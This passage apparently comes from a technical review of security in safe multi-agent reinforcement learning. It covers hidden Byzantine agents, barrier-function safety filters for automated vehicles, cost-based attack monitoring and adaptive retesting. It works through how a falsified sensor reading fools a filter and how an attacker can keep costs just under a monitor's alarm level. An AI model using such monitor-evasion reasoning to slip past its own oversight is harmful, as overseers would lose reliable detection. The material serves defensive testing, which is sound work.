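In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) protect the team's worst-case reward. A central planner announces an action for every agent, but an unknown, fixed group of hijacked agents may replace their own actions after seeing the plan. The planner observes the rewards and the resulting states, but not which agents are hijacked or what any agent actually did.

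They prove that no algorithm can certify security from such records alone. Suppose that a hijacked C drives perfectly for 300 episodes. The records look exactly like those of an honest C, so they give no warning of what C could do in the next episode. Sun and Wang therefore split the team's shortfall against the worst attack into two parts. One is the shortfall under the attack that actually took place, and the other is the amount by which that attack fell short of the worst one. Their algorithm limits the first part to roughly

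$$H^2S\sqrt{AK},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of joint actions and $K$ the number of episodes. The second part remains, however long the team learns. $A$ also grows quickly with the team: six agents with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions. If the developers used negative safety cost as the reward, the same theory would cover worst-case safety, but it would then ignore the task.

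*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) protects the learning process. The agents train without a central computer by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, and an attacker may corrupt a limited number of transmissions at each step. Neighbours relay one another's messages, so an agent can compare several copies and identify the reliable ones. If the network has enough redundancy and the agents' estimates are linear functions of fixed features, learning converges to the same result as it would without an attack.

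With only three vehicles, B receives C's message directly and again through A. If the two copies differ, B cannot tell which one is false. Lee and Panagou also assume that every agent is honest and only the links are unreliable, so their guarantee doesn't cover a hijacked C that sends everyone the same false message. The method doesn't protect the finished policies from false sensor readings either.

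### Safety filters

Many safety filters decide whether to change an action by using a control barrier function, $h$, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. A common condition is

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),$$

where α is between 0 and 1. At the crossing, $h$ could be the distance between two vehicles minus 2 metres. With α = 0.5, vehicles 3 metres apart may be no closer than 2.5 metres at the next step.

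In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) add a learned correction to a team trained on reward alone. The corrected team had a violation rate of 3.3 per cent, although they describe the result as "zero-violation" safety. The rate was 31.2 per cent for the uncorrected team, 8.4 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 2.3 per cent for MACPO. The corrected team covered 83 per cent of its landmarks, compared with 73 per cent for MACPO, so the correction balanced safety and the task well. The correction does not guarantee safety, because training only penalises violations of the barrier condition and a neural network can still make mistakes.

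A filter that calculates its corrections exactly can still fail if it checks only one step ahead, because it may let a vehicle reach a state from which no amount of braking is enough. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) avoid this by predicting what would happen if every vehicle braked to a standstill along its route. Their filter applies the barrier condition to the smallest safety margin in that prediction. Braking therefore always remains a safe option, and they prove that the guarantee holds at every future step of their vehicle model.

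Xu and colleagues ran the filter on deliberately unsafe policies at a simulated roundabout and a simulated intersection. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Filters that looked one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22. The new filter had no collisions in 60 runs and needed 12.6 milliseconds per step. The number of vehicles completing their routes rose from 0.87 to 1.20 per second. They also retrained a policy with the filter running and a penalty for each correction. This reduced the policy's collisions with the filter switched off from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre.

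### Filters under attack

Xu and colleagues assume that all vehicles cooperate and that their messages are reliable and arrive without delay. To compare their method with human drivers, they took recordings of 1,264 vehicles at a roundabout and replaced every human-driven car with a controlled one. The controlled vehicles had no collisions and cut the median travel time from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds, but the test included no human drivers or attackers alongside them.

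Whether the guarantee survives an observation attack depends on which input the attacker reaches. The filter accepts any proposed action, however bad, so false readings that reach only the policy can't defeat it. If the policy and the filter share a sensor, one false reading can deceive both. Suppose that A appears 0.4 metres further away than it is and that B closes in as fast as the barrier condition allows. The distances, in metres, are then:

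| Step | True distance, no attack | Distance the filter receives under attack | True distance under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.70 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.35 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 2.13 | 2.18 | 1.78 |

The filter calculates that every step is safe. If the developers raise the required distance to 2.4 metres, an error of 0.4 metres can no longer bring the vehicles within 2 metres of each other, but the team must also keep the extra distance in clean episodes. This fix requires a known limit on the error, and there may be no such limit when an attacker forges a vehicle's broadcast position.

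An uncooperative vehicle is harder to allow for. If a hijacked C brakes as the filter predicts, the others can brake too and the guarantee should still hold. If C accelerates or leaves its declared route, the prediction is wrong and the guarantee no longer applies. A tester should therefore include hostile vehicles that accelerate and leave their declared routes, which Xu and colleagues did not.

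### Monitoring safety cost

An operator can also try to detect an attack while the team is running. Liu and colleagues explain that reward is tempting to monitor because speed and progress are easy to measure, while a safety violation may be a rare yes-or-no event that nobody notices until something goes wrong. Operators also tend to set a minimum for performance but no maximum, so a vehicle that arrives early raises no alarm. To catch a stealthy attack, the operator has to compare the observed safety cost with the cost expected from the clean tests.

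Take the invented team, with a mean cost of 1.0 when clean and 2.4 under MinMax-C, and suppose that the standard deviations are 1 and 3. The operator averages the cost over $n$ episodes and wants a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and a 95 per cent chance of detecting the attack. Treating the averages as normally distributed, this requires

$$1.0+1.645\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\;\le\;2.4-1.645\,\frac{3}{\sqrt n},$$

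which gives $n = 23$ and an alarm level of 1.34. At the crossing, 23 episodes last less than four minutes, but by then the team has spent about 55 steps within 2 metres. Monitoring of this kind limits how long an attack can last and does little about the first near misses.

Forecasting each episode's cost could be quicker. A cost critic can predict which starting positions are harder. If it predicts a cost of 3 for a difficult start and the observed cost is 3, the operator has no reason for concern. An observed cost of 3 is more suspicious if the critic predicted 0.5. The operator would have to run the critic separately from the vehicles.

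The monitor needs its own measurements. If B's falsified sensor reports a distance of 2.2 metres when the true distance is 1.8, B's log won't show the near miss. A roadside camera that the attacker can't reach would record it.

### Retesting against an adapted attacker

Rerunning the old false readings on a hardened team proves little, because the attacker chose them for the old policies. The tester should fit new critics to the hardened team and search again, and any filter or monitor should stay switched on during the attack. New hostile agents need training against the new policies too. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner beat the old blocker but lost to new ones. The general attacks stay in the retest, and each defence calls for additional ones:

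| Defence | Attacks to add |
|---|---|
| Training under MC or MR | Both attacks with new critics, MAD, and a larger perturbation budget than in training |
| MARTA | Two hijacked members that work together |
| Severity levels | An attack that raises cost without lowering reward, or that changes its aim during an episode |
| Comparing relayed messages | A member that sends false messages itself |
| Safety filter | False readings sent to the filter, and a hostile vehicle that accelerates or leaves its route |
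| Cost monitor | An attack that keeps the average cost just below the alarm level |

The last of these shows how much a monitor can limit an attacker. An attacker who has to stay below 1.34 can add only about 0.3 to the mean cost of 1.0, compared with 1.4 before.

The retest should report reward without an attack alongside safety cost under attack, because a policy can stay safe by doing nothing. One of the drones that Liu and colleagues trained had a safety cost of 0 under every attack, but without an attack it earned a reward of 0.3, compared with 346 for the undefended drone. They excluded policies that earned less than 30 per cent of the undefended policy's reward from their safety rankings.

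Whether a smaller loss is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. Suppose that hardening makes B wait two steps longer in every episode, which loses 0.2 points, and lowers the attacked cost from 2.4 to 1.5. If the operator values avoiding each near-miss step at 3 points, hardening gains 2.7 points per attacked episode. Hardening is then worthwhile if more than about 7 per cent of episodes are under attack, or fewer if it also makes clean episodes safer. But if the developers claim that the team meets its limit under attack, a hardened team that exceeds the limit fails the test, however rare attacks are.

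Part of the improvement may also come from general caution. To find out how much, the developers can train a second team without attacks, with a cost limit tight enough that its clean reward matches the hardened team's. If both teams have the same safety cost under the adapted attacks, the tighter limit would have given the same protection with less effort.
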